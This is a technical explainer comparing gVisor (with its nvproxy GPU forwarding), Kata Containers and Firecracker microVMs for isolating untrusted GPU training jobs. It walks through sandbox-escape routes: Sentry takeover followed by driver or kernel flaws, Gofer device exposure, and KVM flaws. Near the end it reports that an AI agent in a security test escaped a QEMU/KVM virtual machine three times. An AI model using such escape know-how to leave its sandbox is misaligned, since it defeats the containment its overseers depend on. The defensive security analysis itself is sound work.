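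Another approach is a language-level sandbox such as WebAssembly, a program format with no instruction for making a system call. A runtime such as Wasmtime compiles WebAssembly into machine code that should stay within its own memory, but a compiler flaw can break that isolation. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two such flaws.

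gVisor runs ordinary machine code, so a job can use Python, C++ or compiled PyTorch libraries. Go's safety checks apply to the Sentry's code and do not restrict the job at all.

### The security argument

One flaw in the host kernel can be enough to escape an ordinary container, but gVisor's developers argue that escaping their sandbox takes two flaws. The job's system calls go to the Sentry, so an attacker must first find a flaw that lets them run code inside the Sentry's process. They would then have only the Sentry's access to the host, which is limited to a short list of system calls, a user namespace with few capabilities, and the job's own files. To take over the host, they would need a second flaw, in the part of the host kernel that those calls can reach. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both.

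**Memory safety.** Go prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits, such as writing past the end of an array. The developers confine code that bypasses Go's checks to specially named files, and allow no C code in the Sentry. But the Sentry also allocates memory to the job's processes and keeps its own record of which blocks are in use, and Go's checks don't cover errors in that record.

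justi.cz (2018) showed what happens when it is wrong. The Sentry could reclaim memory that one process was still using and give it to another, which let an attacker become root inside the sandbox but not escape. CVE-2026-95702, published in October 2026, was a similar mistake with a worse result. According to stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, the Sentry could free the same memory twice, and an attacker with ordinary container privileges could use this to run code in the Sentry itself. The host's seccomp filter and namespaces still confined the attacker, so the second layer was doing all the work.

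The Sentry reimplements Linux features, so it usually doesn't share Linux's flaws. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) gives the example of CVE-2020-14386, a container escape through Linux's packet sockets that did not affect gVisor.

As of August 2026, gVisor's own security record listed 109 serious vulnerabilities and counted 105 as defended. These include Januscape and an attack through the kernel's encryption interface that appears to be Copy Fail. The record is good evidence that gVisor blocks most attacks on the host kernel, but weaker evidence about its overall security, because the project selected the vulnerabilities from Google's Kubernetes bulletins, which mostly cover the Linux flaws that gVisor was designed to stop.

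One exception was a race condition in runc in which an attacker could swap symbolic links while the runtime prepared a container's files. runsc prepared mounts in a similar way and also needed a patch, so separately written code can contain the same mistake. Two others involved GPUs, one of them a flaw in how set-up code outside the sandbox handled a malicious image.

**The remaining host calls.** The Sentry's filter can allow too much, as in 2018, when it allowed a call that let attackers rename files on the host. Even a call the Sentry needs may reach flawed kernel code. GhostLock, a 2026 Linux flaw, was in the code for futexes, which programs use to make threads wait for one another. The security record lists GhostLock as defended, and the job cannot send its own futex requests to the host, but an attacker who already controlled the Sentry could send any that its filter allowed.

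The two-flaw argument also omits the Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox with somewhat more privilege. CVE-2026-96812, published in September 2026, let an attacker bypass the Sentry because the Gofer could open a device file from a container image and connect the sandbox to a real device on the host. Someone able to deploy an image could use this to run code as root on the host. The flaw affected only hosts that had enabled CUSE, a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs act as devices. On a research cluster where people build their own images, that requirement may have been the only obstacle to an attack.

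The job's code runs directly on the CPU, and gVisor intercepts only system calls and certain memory events, so it cannot stop attacks such as Retbleed, which leaks kernel memory by exploiting how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. Virtual machines have the same weakness. The operator has to rely on updates to the host kernel and the processor's firmware for protection.

### Vulnerabilities published in 2025 and 2026

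stack.watch lists five gVisor vulnerabilities for these two years, with severity scores out of 10:

| Flaw | Published | Kind of mistake | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10026 | January 2025 | Weak hashing | A remote attacker learns a local address and an identifier useful for tracking | 5.3 |
| CVE-2024-10603 | January 2025 | Predictable network port numbers | A remote attacker guesses connection details | 5.3 |
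| CVE-2025-2713 | March 2025 | Process starts with root-like file permissions | An unprivileged user reaches restricted files | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-96812 | September 2026 | Gofer exposes a host device | Root code execution on the host | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-95702 | October 2026 | Memory freed twice | Code execution in the Sentry | 8.5 |

Updating gVisor promptly would have helped with at least two of these flaws. CVE-2026-95702 affects versions before 20260831.0, which, judging by its number, came out more than five weeks before the flaw was published. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) says the flaw it describes affects only versions before 20240325.0, which apparently came out a year before the public notice.

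The five CVEs do not show how many bugs the Sentry has. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says the project generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary, so a bug that gives an attacker root inside the sandbox would not normally get one. Under the same policy, taking over the Sentry is a notable bug but not an escape, because the attacker still has to get past the host's restrictions.

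The policy also excludes escapes that the operator's configuration makes possible. For example, if an operator mounts the host's Docker control socket inside a gVisor sandbox, hostile code could use the socket to start a container outside gVisor. The project does not treat this as a vulnerability, because an ordinary container with the same socket would allow the same attack.

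## How gVisor gives a sandboxed program a GPU

The Sentry answers most of a job's system calls itself, but it has no GPU driver of its own. gVisor therefore uses driver call forwarding, in which a component called nvproxy copies a program's GPU commands out of the sandbox and reissues them to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), gVisor's design proposal, aims to let sandboxed programs use CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. It leaves out graphics and does not try to isolate GPU jobs from one another any better than the driver and the hardware already do.

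### Forwarding one command

A job in gVisor finds the usual GPU device files, but they belong to the Sentry. When the example fine-tuning script first uses a GPU, PyTorch calls NVIDIA's CUDA library, which asks the driver to create a series of objects, such as a queue for GPU work. Later commands refer to each object by a number. A request to create one goes through five steps:

1. The library fills in a parameter structure in the job's memory. The structure gives the class of object and points to a second structure with settings for that class. The library then makes an ioctl call on the driver's control file.
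2. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry checks whether nvproxy implements this command and this class. If it does not, the call fails and the host's driver never receives it.
3. The Sentry copies the parameter structure, and everything it points to, into its own memory. It changes the pointers so that they lead to the copies.
4. The Sentry makes the ioctl call to the host's driver, which creates the object and writes its answer into the Sentry's copy.
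5. The Sentry copies the answer back into the job's memory, and the library continues.

The Sentry needs a structure's exact layout to copy it correctly, so gVisor's developers must write support for each command and each class separately. The proposal lists what a minimal CUDA program needed on one virtual machine. The program sent 14 different commands to the main driver and 10 to the part that manages unified memory. One of the 14 is a wrapper for a second layer of control commands, of which the program used several dozen. The developers could not find nine of these control commands in NVIDIA's published driver source code.

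### Mapping GPU memory

Commands are small, but datasets and model weights are not, and they mostly do not travel inside ioctl calls. The program maps memory instead. The driver makes the memory appear at addresses the program can use, and ordinary CPU instructions then read and write it. For memory on the GPU, this takes three steps:

1. The program opens the control file or a GPU's device file again, which gives it a new file descriptor.
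2. It sends a mapping command through a descriptor that it already had and names the new one as a parameter. The driver attaches the details of the mapping to the new descriptor but does not yet change the program's memory.
3. The program calls mmap, the system call that maps a file into memory, on the new descriptor.

gVisor opens a separate host descriptor for each one that the program opens. The Sentry sends the mapping command in the second step, but the mapping in the third has to appear in the program's memory, not the Sentry's. NVIDIA's driver allows this because it accepts the two calls from different processes. Under Systrap, gVisor's default way of intercepting system calls, the job's code runs in host processes of its own, and gVisor makes the mapping there.

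After that, the processor handles each read and write directly, without a system call for gVisor to intercept. Perot notes that most communication with the GPU uses this kind of shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead. The drawback is that the Sentry can detect when a job sets up a mapping but cannot inspect the data or GPU code that later passes through it.

### Pinned memory

A GPU can also fetch data, such as the next training batch, from main memory by DMA. The data must not move while the GPU is using it, so the driver pins the pages in physical memory. A program requests this by giving the driver an address in the program's own memory.

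The Sentry replaces that address with one of its own before calling the host, because the driver will look up the address in the Sentry's memory, where the job's original address would point to something else or nothing. To get a valid address, the Sentry reserves an unused range of its own addresses, maps the job's pages into it in the right order and passes the driver the start of that range. It can remove this mapping as soon as the call returns, because the driver has pinned the physical pages.

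The Sentry must also keep those pages marked as in use until the job frees the object. If it released them too early, it could give them to another process in the sandbox while the GPU was still writing to them. Go's checks would not catch this mistake, just as they missed the flaw that justi.cz described in 2018.

### Unified memory

CUDA programs usually allocate GPU memory and copy data into it explicitly. With unified memory, a program gets one block that both the CPU and the GPU can use, and the driver moves its pages between main memory and GPU memory on demand. If the GPU accesses a page that is in main memory, it raises a page fault, and the driver moves the page to GPU memory.

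The Sentry cannot detect the GPU's page faults, so it cannot give the program a separate buffer and copy data across when the GPU needs it. It has to map the driver's unified memory file directly into the program's address space, as would happen without gVisor.

NVIDIA's driver requires the address of each unified memory mapping to equal its offset in the driver's file, so a block at a given offset can appear at only one address in any process that maps it. This causes little trouble under Systrap because the program's host process can use the required address. The Sentry needs its own mapping only if the program passes unified memory to a system call, for example to read a dataset file straight into it. The proposal describes a way to support this with extra copying and special driver commands.

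Unified memory is uncommon in code written for speed. The developers found only one use of it in PyTorch outside the tests, and none in TensorFlow. The rule about addresses still matters for programs that never request unified memory, because CUDA itself uses a small unified memory mapping in them.

### Why CUDA jobs cannot use the KVM platform

gVisor's KVM platform runs the job's code inside a virtual machine that the Sentry manages. GPU memory cannot go straight into a separate host process, as it does under Systrap. The Sentry has to map it at its own addresses first and then pass the mapping on to the virtual machine.

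Processor caching was an early concern. A CPU caches recently used memory and may delay a write, which is harmless for ordinary data. With memory on a device, the GPU could miss a command that was still in the CPU's cache. The driver therefore restricts caching for many of its mappings. The processor reads these restrictions from its page tables, which also translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Under Systrap, the host kernel fills in the page tables and gets the right setting from the driver. On the KVM platform, the Sentry fills in the virtual machine's page tables and marks every page as fully cacheable. The proposal put off KVM support, warning that wrong settings would cause unpredictable failures.

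In *Support for KVM when using nvproxy*, Weld (2024) asked gVisor's developers whether caching was still the obstacle. Jamie Liu of Google replied that it probably wasn't on x86 processors, and that the main known problem was unified memory. Three months later, in *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm*, nixprime (2025) was less hopeful about caching. On Intel processors, Linux's KVM code mostly applies the right restrictions regardless of what the Sentry has written. AMD processors have the same ability, but KVM doesn't use it, so the Sentry's settings would have to be correct.

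Unified memory is harder to fix. The Sentry must map each block at the one address that the driver allows, and it may already be using that address for something else. nixprime found that CUDA programs always map 2 MB of unified memory at a fixed address. In limited testing, this small mapping worked if the Sentry took the address only when it was free. Programs that requested unified memory themselves still failed some of the time, because Linux and gVisor randomise where they place things in memory. The same training job could therefore succeed on one run and crash on the next.

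nixprime considered this probably unacceptable for services that run arbitrary GPU programs, which is what a research cluster does. The Sentry could instead try to keep the program away from addresses that would collide, but this would be unreliable and would reveal the Sentry's memory layout to the job. Attackers find that kind of information useful.

The restriction appears to remain in place, since nixprime's issue is still open, with nobody assigned to it and no proposed code attached. A CUDA job in gVisor therefore has to use Systrap. This is no loss on a rented node that is already a virtual machine, where the developers recommend Systrap anyway. On a company's own DGX servers, the job can't use the faster platform, though this may barely slow a training script that makes few system calls.

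### Matching driver versions

NVIDIA does not promise to keep its driver commands the same between versions. If a new driver moved a field within a structure, nvproxy could copy the wrong bytes or miss a pointer. gVisor's source file *nvproxy.go* (2023) therefore checks the host's driver version against a list and provides a GPU only if the version is on it. gVisor's July 2025 code listing, *package nvproxy*, shows that each supported version has its own set of commands and object classes.

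Ordinary containers need only NVIDIA's libraries to match the host's driver. With gVisor, the Sentry must know that driver version too.

This makes security updates harder to apply. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), published on 19 May, covers flaws that the company fixed in Linux driver versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. To get the fixes, an operator using gVisor needed one of those drivers and a gVisor release that recognised it. If the gVisor release came later, the operator had to choose between running a driver with known flaws and stopping sandboxed GPU jobs.

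Google handles driver compatibility on GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. According to Google Cloud's guide to running gVisor there, *GKE Sandbox*, the latest and default drivers for each supported GPU are compatible. An AI developer with its own cluster has to check compatibility before every driver update. Google's list of supported GPUs includes the H200, B200 and GB200, but not the B300 used in the example node. Google excludes the older V100 and P100 because they need NVIDIA's proprietary driver. RDMA does not work automatically either, and gVisor handles it with a separate component, rdmaproxy.

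### What nvproxy restricts

A program in gVisor can send the driver only commands that nvproxy implements, and the Sentry builds a fresh copy of each command to pass to the driver. This narrows the attack surface to roughly what CUDA programs need. The same checks apply to a hostile program that bypasses NVIDIA's libraries.

gVisor could also refuse particular values inside permitted commands. The developers expected this to slow their work, and warned that rules added after launch could break jobs that people already relied on.

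The driver also provides some isolation. By default, a program cannot use objects that another program created through a different descriptor for the control file. The proposal suggests that the Sentry could track every object and enforce this rule too if the driver's check proved inadequate.

All these checks depend on the Sentry working properly. If an attacker takes it over, only the host's restrictions on the Sentry remain. One of these, seccomp, is weak here because it cannot follow pointers to read the object class or the number of a control command inside its wrapper. The attacker could therefore send control commands that nvproxy would have refused.

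This weakens gVisor's argument that an escape requires two flaws. An attacker who had taken over the Sentry, as CVE-2026-95702 allowed, could look for the second flaw in much of NVIDIA's driver as well as in the host kernel calls the Sentry can make.

gVisor does not remove the privileged set-up code either. The proposal recommends using NVIDIA's toolkit to prepare the container, and Perot's instructions for running Stable Diffusion install it. A malicious image that exploits the toolkit attacks the host before the Sentry has any of the job's system calls to check.

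### Driver flaws in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA regularly publishes long lists of driver flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that the bulletin of 30 September covered 98 flaws in the display driver, which is NVIDIA's name for its GPU driver even on servers without a screen. NVIDIA rated 63 of them high severity and 35 medium. They included reads and writes outside the intended memory, faulty access controls and confusion between types of data. The total covers both Windows and Linux, and some of the flaws are in firmware (software that runs on the device), so a job on a Linux GPU node could attack fewer than 98.

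Flaws that do affect Linux can be serious. CVE-2026-24187, from the May bulletin, is a use-after-free, in which the driver keeps using memory it has already released. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists code execution and higher privileges among the possible results. OSG (2026), a consortium that connects research computing centres, called the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members of the problems NVIDIA announced that month. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) describes a flaw from a year earlier that allowed memory access outside the permitted bounds, with a severity of 7.3.

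It is hard to tell how many of these flaws nvproxy blocks. In 2023, the developers wrote that NVIDIA published too little about its flaws for them to estimate the benefit of filtering parameters. The descriptions are still not much more helpful. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026), for example, places a flaw in "a kernel mode layer handler" without naming the command that leads to it.

### Does gVisor protect the host from GPU driver bugs?

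Whether it does depends on where the bug is.

Suppose the driver mishandles a command that only graphics programs use, and nvproxy does not implement that command. If a malicious package in the example job sends it, the Sentry returns an error and the host's driver never runs the faulty code. In an ordinary container, the same package could have taken over the node. gVisor protects the node in this case, although an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry might still reach the command.

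The set of blocked commands can also shrink. gVisor's developers allow more commands when new programs need them, and the filters depend on which driver capabilities the operator enables, such as computing or graphics. nixprime mentions that some containers request every capability when they need only one. An operator who grants such requests may expose driver code that a training job never uses.

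**A flaw in an allowed command.** Suppose the driver code that creates or frees an ordinary CUDA object has a flaw. The Sentry recognises the command, copies it and sends it to the host's driver, where it triggers the same flaw as it would from an ordinary container. The attacker doesn't need to take over the Sentry, so this one flaw is enough to gain control of the host's kernel if it allows code execution there.

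Copying parameters helps against some driver bugs. A driver may check a parameter and then read it again before using it, which gives a hostile program time to change the value. Under gVisor, the driver reads the Sentry's copy, which the program cannot alter. Copying would not help if two valid commands interfered with each other inside the driver, or if a series of correct commands led the driver to use memory it had already freed. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* describes a race condition that can leak sensitive memory on Linux without specifying the kind of race, so it is unclear from the description whether copying would prevent it.

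The operator still has to patch the GPU driver when jobs run in gVisor. According to *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026), NVIDIA disclosed a more recent driver flaw, CVE-2026-65152, on 7 December and rated its severity 8.8. The Linux driver checked permissions incorrectly, so a user with access to the GPU device files could change memory that was shared with the host and should have been read-only. gVisor will not stop the attack if it needs only commands that nvproxy forwards.

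An escape of this kind would probably not appear in gVisor's vulnerability record. gVisor's policy is to assign a CVE number only if the same problem would not occur in a different sandbox, and a flaw in NVIDIA's driver would also affect an ordinary container. The short list of gVisor CVEs is therefore not evidence that its GPU support is safe.

nvproxy handles requests to the driver, but the GPU runs the job's code and moves data without involving the Sentry. If a flaw in the GPU hardware let one program read another's memory, gVisor would not detect or prevent the access. gVisor also relies on the driver and the IOMMU to limit which parts of main memory the GPU can reach.

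Hardware flaws and driver flaws are not always easy to tell apart. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a problem with Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU into partitions. The hardware keeps the partitions apart, but the driver configures them, and an unsafe default setting could corrupt data or cause a hang when an administrator changed the partitions. This might affect a sandboxed job even if it never sent a suspicious command.

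GKE Sandbox still protects against Linux kernel flaws when a job uses a GPU, but Google Cloud says it "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities". Operators who want to keep hostile commands away from the host's GPU driver can use VFIO to assign the whole GPU to a virtual machine that runs its own driver. Google also advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxes, because the GPU does not fully isolate them.

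## Kata Containers, Firecracker and other microVMs

A job in a microVM runs on its own ordinary Linux kernel instead of gVisor's Sentry, and the processor isolates that kernel from the host. Bhardwaj (2026), in *From fork() to Fleet*, explains that "micro" describes the VMM, which uses less memory, offers fewer devices and starts faster than older ones. The guest, the system inside the virtual machine, can still be a complete Linux installation.

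### How the processor separates guest from host

Hardware virtualization divides the CPU's work between a host side and a guest side, each with its own user mode and kernel mode. Intel calls these VMX root mode and VMX non-root mode. A guest kernel runs in kernel mode on the guest side, so it has full control of the guest's processes but none over the host. If it tries to do something reserved for the host, the CPU pauses the guest and switches to the host's kernel, a switch called an exit.

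Memory is divided in a similar way. The guest kernel keeps page tables that translate a program's addresses into addresses the guest treats as physical. The CPU then translates those again using a second set of tables, which the host controls. A hostile guest kernel can write anything in its own tables but still cannot reach a page the host has not given it.

On Linux, KVM manages the second set of tables and handles exits. KVM is part of the host's kernel, and a VMM uses it through a device file. The VMM sets aside memory for the guest, loads a kernel into it, prepares the virtual disks and network cards, and calls KVM to run the guest.

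### A system call and a disk write

Suppose the example fine-tuning script runs in a microVM and makes a system call to get its process ID. The CPU switches from user mode to kernel mode within the guest, and the guest's kernel returns the ID without involving the host's kernel or the VMM. Most system calls work this way, including those an attacker makes. An attacker who used Copy Fail in a guest with an unpatched kernel could become root in that guest, but would not gain control of the host.

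Saving results to a virtual disk does involve the host:

1. The script asks to write to a file. The guest's kernel copies the data into its own page cache, and the script continues.
2. Later, the guest's file system chooses disk blocks for the data and passes the request to a virtio driver. Virtio is a standard for virtual devices whose drivers are written to work with a VMM instead of real hardware.
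3. The driver puts the request in a queue in guest memory, which the VMM can also read, and notifies the virtual disk.
4. The notification causes an exit, and KVM passes it to the VMM.
5. The VMM reads the request, checks it, and makes an ordinary system call to write the data to the host file that stores the disk's contents.
6. The VMM marks the request as finished, and KVM sends the guest an interrupt.

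A hostile guest kernel can put any values it likes in that queue, so the code that reads it is part of the attack surface. Mistakes occur even in small VMMs. In June 2026, Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed a flaw that let a guest make the VMM allocate more host memory than the guest had supplied for a request. Another flaw could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker treated as freed. Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but does not check whether a VMM's record of guest memory is correct. gVisor is written in Go, which leaves the same gap.

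An operator can also share a host folder with the guest. Bhardwaj prefers a virtual disk because many operations on a shared folder involve the host, while a guest with its own disk can serve more requests from its cache.

### VMMs and container runtimes

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are virtual machine monitors (VMMs). They need a kernel and a disk, and do not support container images. Kata Containers is a container runtime that accepts the same images and Kubernetes requests as runc, but starts a virtual machine through one of several VMMs. Kata can use Firecracker as its VMM, so it makes little sense to compare the two for safety.

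QEMU is the long-established VMM on Linux. It supports many kinds of processor and device, and many escapes have targeted its device code, which is written in C. Bhardwaj's former team at Google wrote a smaller VMM in Rust, crosvm, to run Linux on Chromebooks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Firecracker from crosvm to run short server functions. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, Firecracker's developers removed more than half of crosvm's code.

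When AWS announced Firecracker in 2018, it had no emulated BIOS, no accelerators and no passthrough (giving a physical device to one virtual machine). It boots only fairly recent Linux kernels built with particular settings. Cloud Hypervisor shares some components with Firecracker but has a wider purpose, and it supports passthrough. QEMU can now run microVMs too. Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* describes QEMU's stripped-down microVM machine type, which was inspired by Firecracker and does not offer GPU passthrough without extra configuration.

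Kata Containers compares four VMMs that it can use, and Kata Containers' *Hypervisors* lists which of them it supports with GPUs:

| VMM | Written in | Shared folders | Passthrough | GPU support in Kata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dragonball | Rust | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firecracker | Rust | No | No | No |

To give a Kata container a GPU, the VMM has to support passthrough, and the runtime has to find the device, prepare a guest with the right driver and make the GPU available to the container. Kata's developers have concentrated on doing this with QEMU, so a researcher who needs a GPU under Kata gets the VMM with the lowest security isolation rating in the developers' own comparison. They rate QEMU's isolation as good and that of the other three VMMs as excellent.

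### How Kata starts a job

An operator selects Kata with one setting in the pod's description. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation*, from a Kubernetes project for running AI agents, uses the same setting to choose between Kata and gVisor. Kata then starts the pod as follows:

1. The container software on the node calls Kata's runtime where it would otherwise call runc.
2. The runtime starts a VMM, which boots a guest with a kernel chosen by the operator or supplied with Kata.
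3. A program called the Kata agent starts inside the guest and waits for instructions. They arrive over vsock, a kind of connection between a host and its guests.
4. The runtime makes the container's files available through a virtual disk or a shared folder.
5. The runtime tells the agent to start the container, and the agent creates it from namespaces and cgroups inside the guest.

Red Hat describes the agent as a supervisor for the guest's containers and their processes. The agent is there for convenience and does not protect the host. A job that takes over the guest kernel also controls the agent, so the host runtime has to treat the agent's replies as hostile input.

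Kata creates one virtual machine for each pod, so all containers in a pod share the guest's kernel. Suppose an operator puts a helper container beside the training script to fetch data with a storage credential that the script should not see. If a package imported by the script exploits that kernel, it can read the credential from the helper's memory, just as it could with two ordinary containers. To give the two containers separate kernels, the operator has to put the helper in its own pod.

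Kata's settings can also let an attacker escape the sandbox. Versions before 3.31.0 had an unsafe default, which GCVE lists as CVE-2026-44210. It let anyone who could create a pod change the options of the host program that shares folders with the guest. They could make it share the host's entire file system, even though the processor, KVM and the VMM all worked correctly. As with the flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, privileged code on the host accepted settings from untrusted users.

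In July, Vancsa (2026) announced in *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* that a Rust runtime had replaced the Go version as Kata's default. The new runtime normally uses Dragonball, a VMM from Alibaba and Ant Group that runs in the same process as the runtime. The announcement lists QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor as alternatives and does not mention Firecracker, although Kata's documentation still names a Firecracker configuration file for the new runtime. The Go version will receive fixes until at least Kata 5.0.0, which the developers expect in early 2028.

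Li, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built RunD, Alibaba's container runtime for serverless functions, from Kata's runtime to start many small virtual machines at once. The virtual machines on a node share one read-only copy of the system files, and each has a temporary disk for its own changes. Linux rewrites parts of its own code as it boots, which would normally leave each guest with a slightly different kernel in memory. RunD copies new guests from a template whose kernel already contains those changes, so the guests can share most of it. When the paper appeared, Alibaba was using RunD for almost four billion function calls a day.

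### Firecracker's jailer

Guest code that exploits a flaw in a virtual device may take over the VMM, which is an ordinary process on the host. Firecracker runs one VMM process for each microVM. Before any guest code runs, a separate program called the jailer limits what this process can do.

*The jailer* (2021) describes how the jailer starts Firecracker. The jailer prepares a private directory that Firecracker will see as the root of the file system. It creates two device files there, one for KVM and one for virtual networking, and makes an unprivileged user their owner. If the operator has named a network namespace, the jailer joins it. It then switches from root to the unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker. Firecracker's documentation also describes options for a separate process ID namespace, cgroups and other resource limits.

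These are the same kernel features that containers use, but the jailer applies them to the VMM instead of the researcher's job. An attacker who escapes the guest into a jailed Firecracker process has few privileges and little to steal, and needs another flaw to control the host. An operator who starts Firecracker directly, perhaps because it is simpler during testing, loses this second barrier, and the difference isn't visible from inside the guest.

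Other VMMs divide their privileges differently. In crosvm, each virtual device can run in its own jail, so an attacker who takes over the virtual disk does not gain access to the network. Cloud Hypervisor applies a separate seccomp filter to each of its threads.

### Nested virtualization on rented GPU nodes

Kata Containers, like any runtime that relies on KVM, requires either a physical machine or nested virtualization. A company's own DGX server meets this requirement. A rented GPU node is often already a virtual machine, so whether it can run microVMs depends on the provider.

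AWS describes nested virtualization as three layers: its own hypervisor on the physical machine, the customer's rented instance, and the virtual machines the customer starts inside it. On common processors, an exit from the innermost guest goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which then passes it to KVM in the rented instance, and this extra work makes exits slower. Google Cloud warns that nested virtual machines may lose 10% or more of their speed on CPU-bound work, and possibly more on I/O-bound work.

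The more basic problem is that nested virtualization may be unavailable. As of June 2026, AWS supported it on several general-purpose, memory-optimized and storage-optimized instance families, but on none of its GPU families. Where a provider does allow it on GPU instances, the GPU has to be passed through twice, first from the host to the rented instance and then from the instance to its guest. The instance needs a virtual IOMMU to do the second step safely.

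An operator can rent a whole physical machine instead, if the provider offers one with the right GPUs. Red Hat describes an extension to Kata called peer pods, which avoids nesting by creating the pod's virtual machine on a different host. The cloud's hypervisor then separates the job from the Kubernetes node, but each job needs a new cloud instance.

Nested virtualization also enlarges the attack surface, because the outer hypervisor has to emulate the processor's virtualization features for its guest. Januscape, a KVM escape flaw disclosed on 6 July 2026, was in the code that does this. Arnold (2026) reports in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that it affected Intel and AMD systems and every release of Ubuntu. The flaw was 16 years old, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. To exploit it, an attacker needed root in a guest that had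 nested virtualization available from the host.

A company that runs microVMs on its own servers can withhold nested virtualization from its jobs, because a training script doesn't need to start virtual machines. A customer who runs microVMs on rented nodes needs the provider to offer nested virtualization, and only the provider can patch the outer kernel. The provider may also withdraw the feature. iximiuz Labs, the training site that published *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, turned off nested virtualization after a series of KVM and Linux flaws and had to suspend its Firecracker course.

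### Where virtual machine escapes begin

What an attacker gains from a flaw depends on which part of the system contains it.

| Location of the flaw | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's kernel | Control of the guest only | Copy Fail in an unpatched guest |
| Virtual device in the VMM | The VMM's process, with whatever privileges it has | Past escapes through QEMU's devices |
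| KVM | Control of the host | Januscape |
| Host set-up or file-sharing program | Whatever that program can reach | CVE-2026-44210 in Kata |

One serious flaw in KVM can be enough for an attacker to escape a virtual machine, because KVM runs in the host's kernel. Firecracker's jailer offers little protection against such an escape, because the attacker never has to pass through the VMM's process. Bhardwaj therefore overstates the security of virtual machines by describing an escape as a chain in which the attacker defeats KVM and then a device.

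The operator has to patch both the guest and host kernels, because an old guest kernel makes the first stage of an attack easier and an old host kernel may let an attacker escape the VM.

In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that an AI agent had escaped a QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times, the last time after a tester had updated and trimmed the VM's software. An operator can no longer assume that fixing a full VMM's known flaws is enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. This matters particularly for GPU jobs because Kata's GPU support depends on QEMU.

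That result may not apply to smaller VMMs such as Firecracker. The same agent also attacked Firecracker and crashed the host, but did not escape. This is encouraging evidence for a small device model, though it comes from one agent with limited time. The crash came from flaws in the Linux kernel, and a smaller VMM still depends on KVM. On a shared GPU node, even a host crash would end every training run on the machine.

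### The dispute between microVMs and gVisor

Bhardwaj advises developers of agent sandboxes to start with microVMs and consider something else only if those fail. The main reason is that an attacker who takes over a microVM's guest kernel still doesn't control the host, whereas containers share the host's kernel. Escaping gVisor usually takes two flaws, but AI models are getting better at combining them. Bhardwaj adds that engineers can often speed up a slow system, whereas a company may never regain the trust it loses in a breach.

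Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA argued for virtual machines by saying "If it's shared, it's vulnerable", according to Superuser, the magazine of the foundation that hosts Kata.

gVisor's developers answer mainly on cost. A gVisor sandbox doesn't have to start virtual hardware or boot a guest kernel, and because it returns idle memory to the host, they say, each node can hold far more sandboxes. They also point out that it needs no nested virtualization.

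Taking over a microVM's guest kernel does not give an attacker control of the host, but neither does taking over gVisor's Sentry. It is more useful to compare the two stages of each attack. The guest's Linux kernel is probably easier to take over than the Sentry, because attackers can use any public exploit for a Linux bug that the operator has not patched. Reaching the host is then harder from the microVM if its VMM is small, since the attacker can reach only KVM and a few virtual devices. Kaiser's rule doesn't settle which design is safer, because every virtual machine on a node shares KVM and the processor.

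**Density.** A guest kernel uses memory even when the job is idle. Li and colleagues measured 94 MB of overhead for a 128 MB container under Kata with Firecracker. The 5 MB often quoted for Firecracker counts only the VMM. A guest also tends to keep freed memory until the host reclaims it. RunD reduced the overhead to less than 20 MB, so much of it comes from the design of the runtime and the guest. Memory overhead may still determine how many servers a company needs to run thousands of small sandboxes for model-written code during training, but it is irrelevant to the example job, which takes all of a node's GPUs.

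Operators can shorten a microVM's start-up time by keeping some guests ready in advance or restoring them from a saved copy of memory, which Bhardwaj says can take milliseconds. Restoring is harder with a GPU. Cloud Hypervisor's snapshots, for example, omit the state of a passed-through device, according to Depot. gVisor's developers say they can save and restore a sandbox together with its NVIDIA GPU memory. This could help a service that loads large models on demand, but a few seconds of start-up time hardly matter in a three-day training run.

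**Nested virtualization.** gVisor's developers have the stronger case on rented GPU instances that lack nested virtualization, because microVMs cannot run there and gVisor with Systrap runs normally. This argument doesn't apply to a company's own servers.

Much of Bhardwaj's case depends on replacing QEMU with something smaller, which GPU access often prevents. Firecracker cannot pass a GPU to a guest, and Kata supports GPUs only with QEMU. Cloud Hypervisor can pass a GPU to a guest outside Kata, but the operator then has to build the container support that Kata would have supplied. Bhardwaj concedes that GPUs are harder to use with microVMs. The virtual graphics device virtio-gpu mainly serves graphics programs. A GPU passed through whole can belong to only one sandbox at a time, though some hardware and drivers can divide a GPU between guests.

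gVisor is easier to use with a GPU, but one flaw in a driver command that nvproxy forwards can be enough for an escape. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, and the same flaw gives the attacker only the guest's kernel. To reach the host, the attacker would then have to find a flaw in QEMU, in KVM or in the way the host confines the GPU itself.

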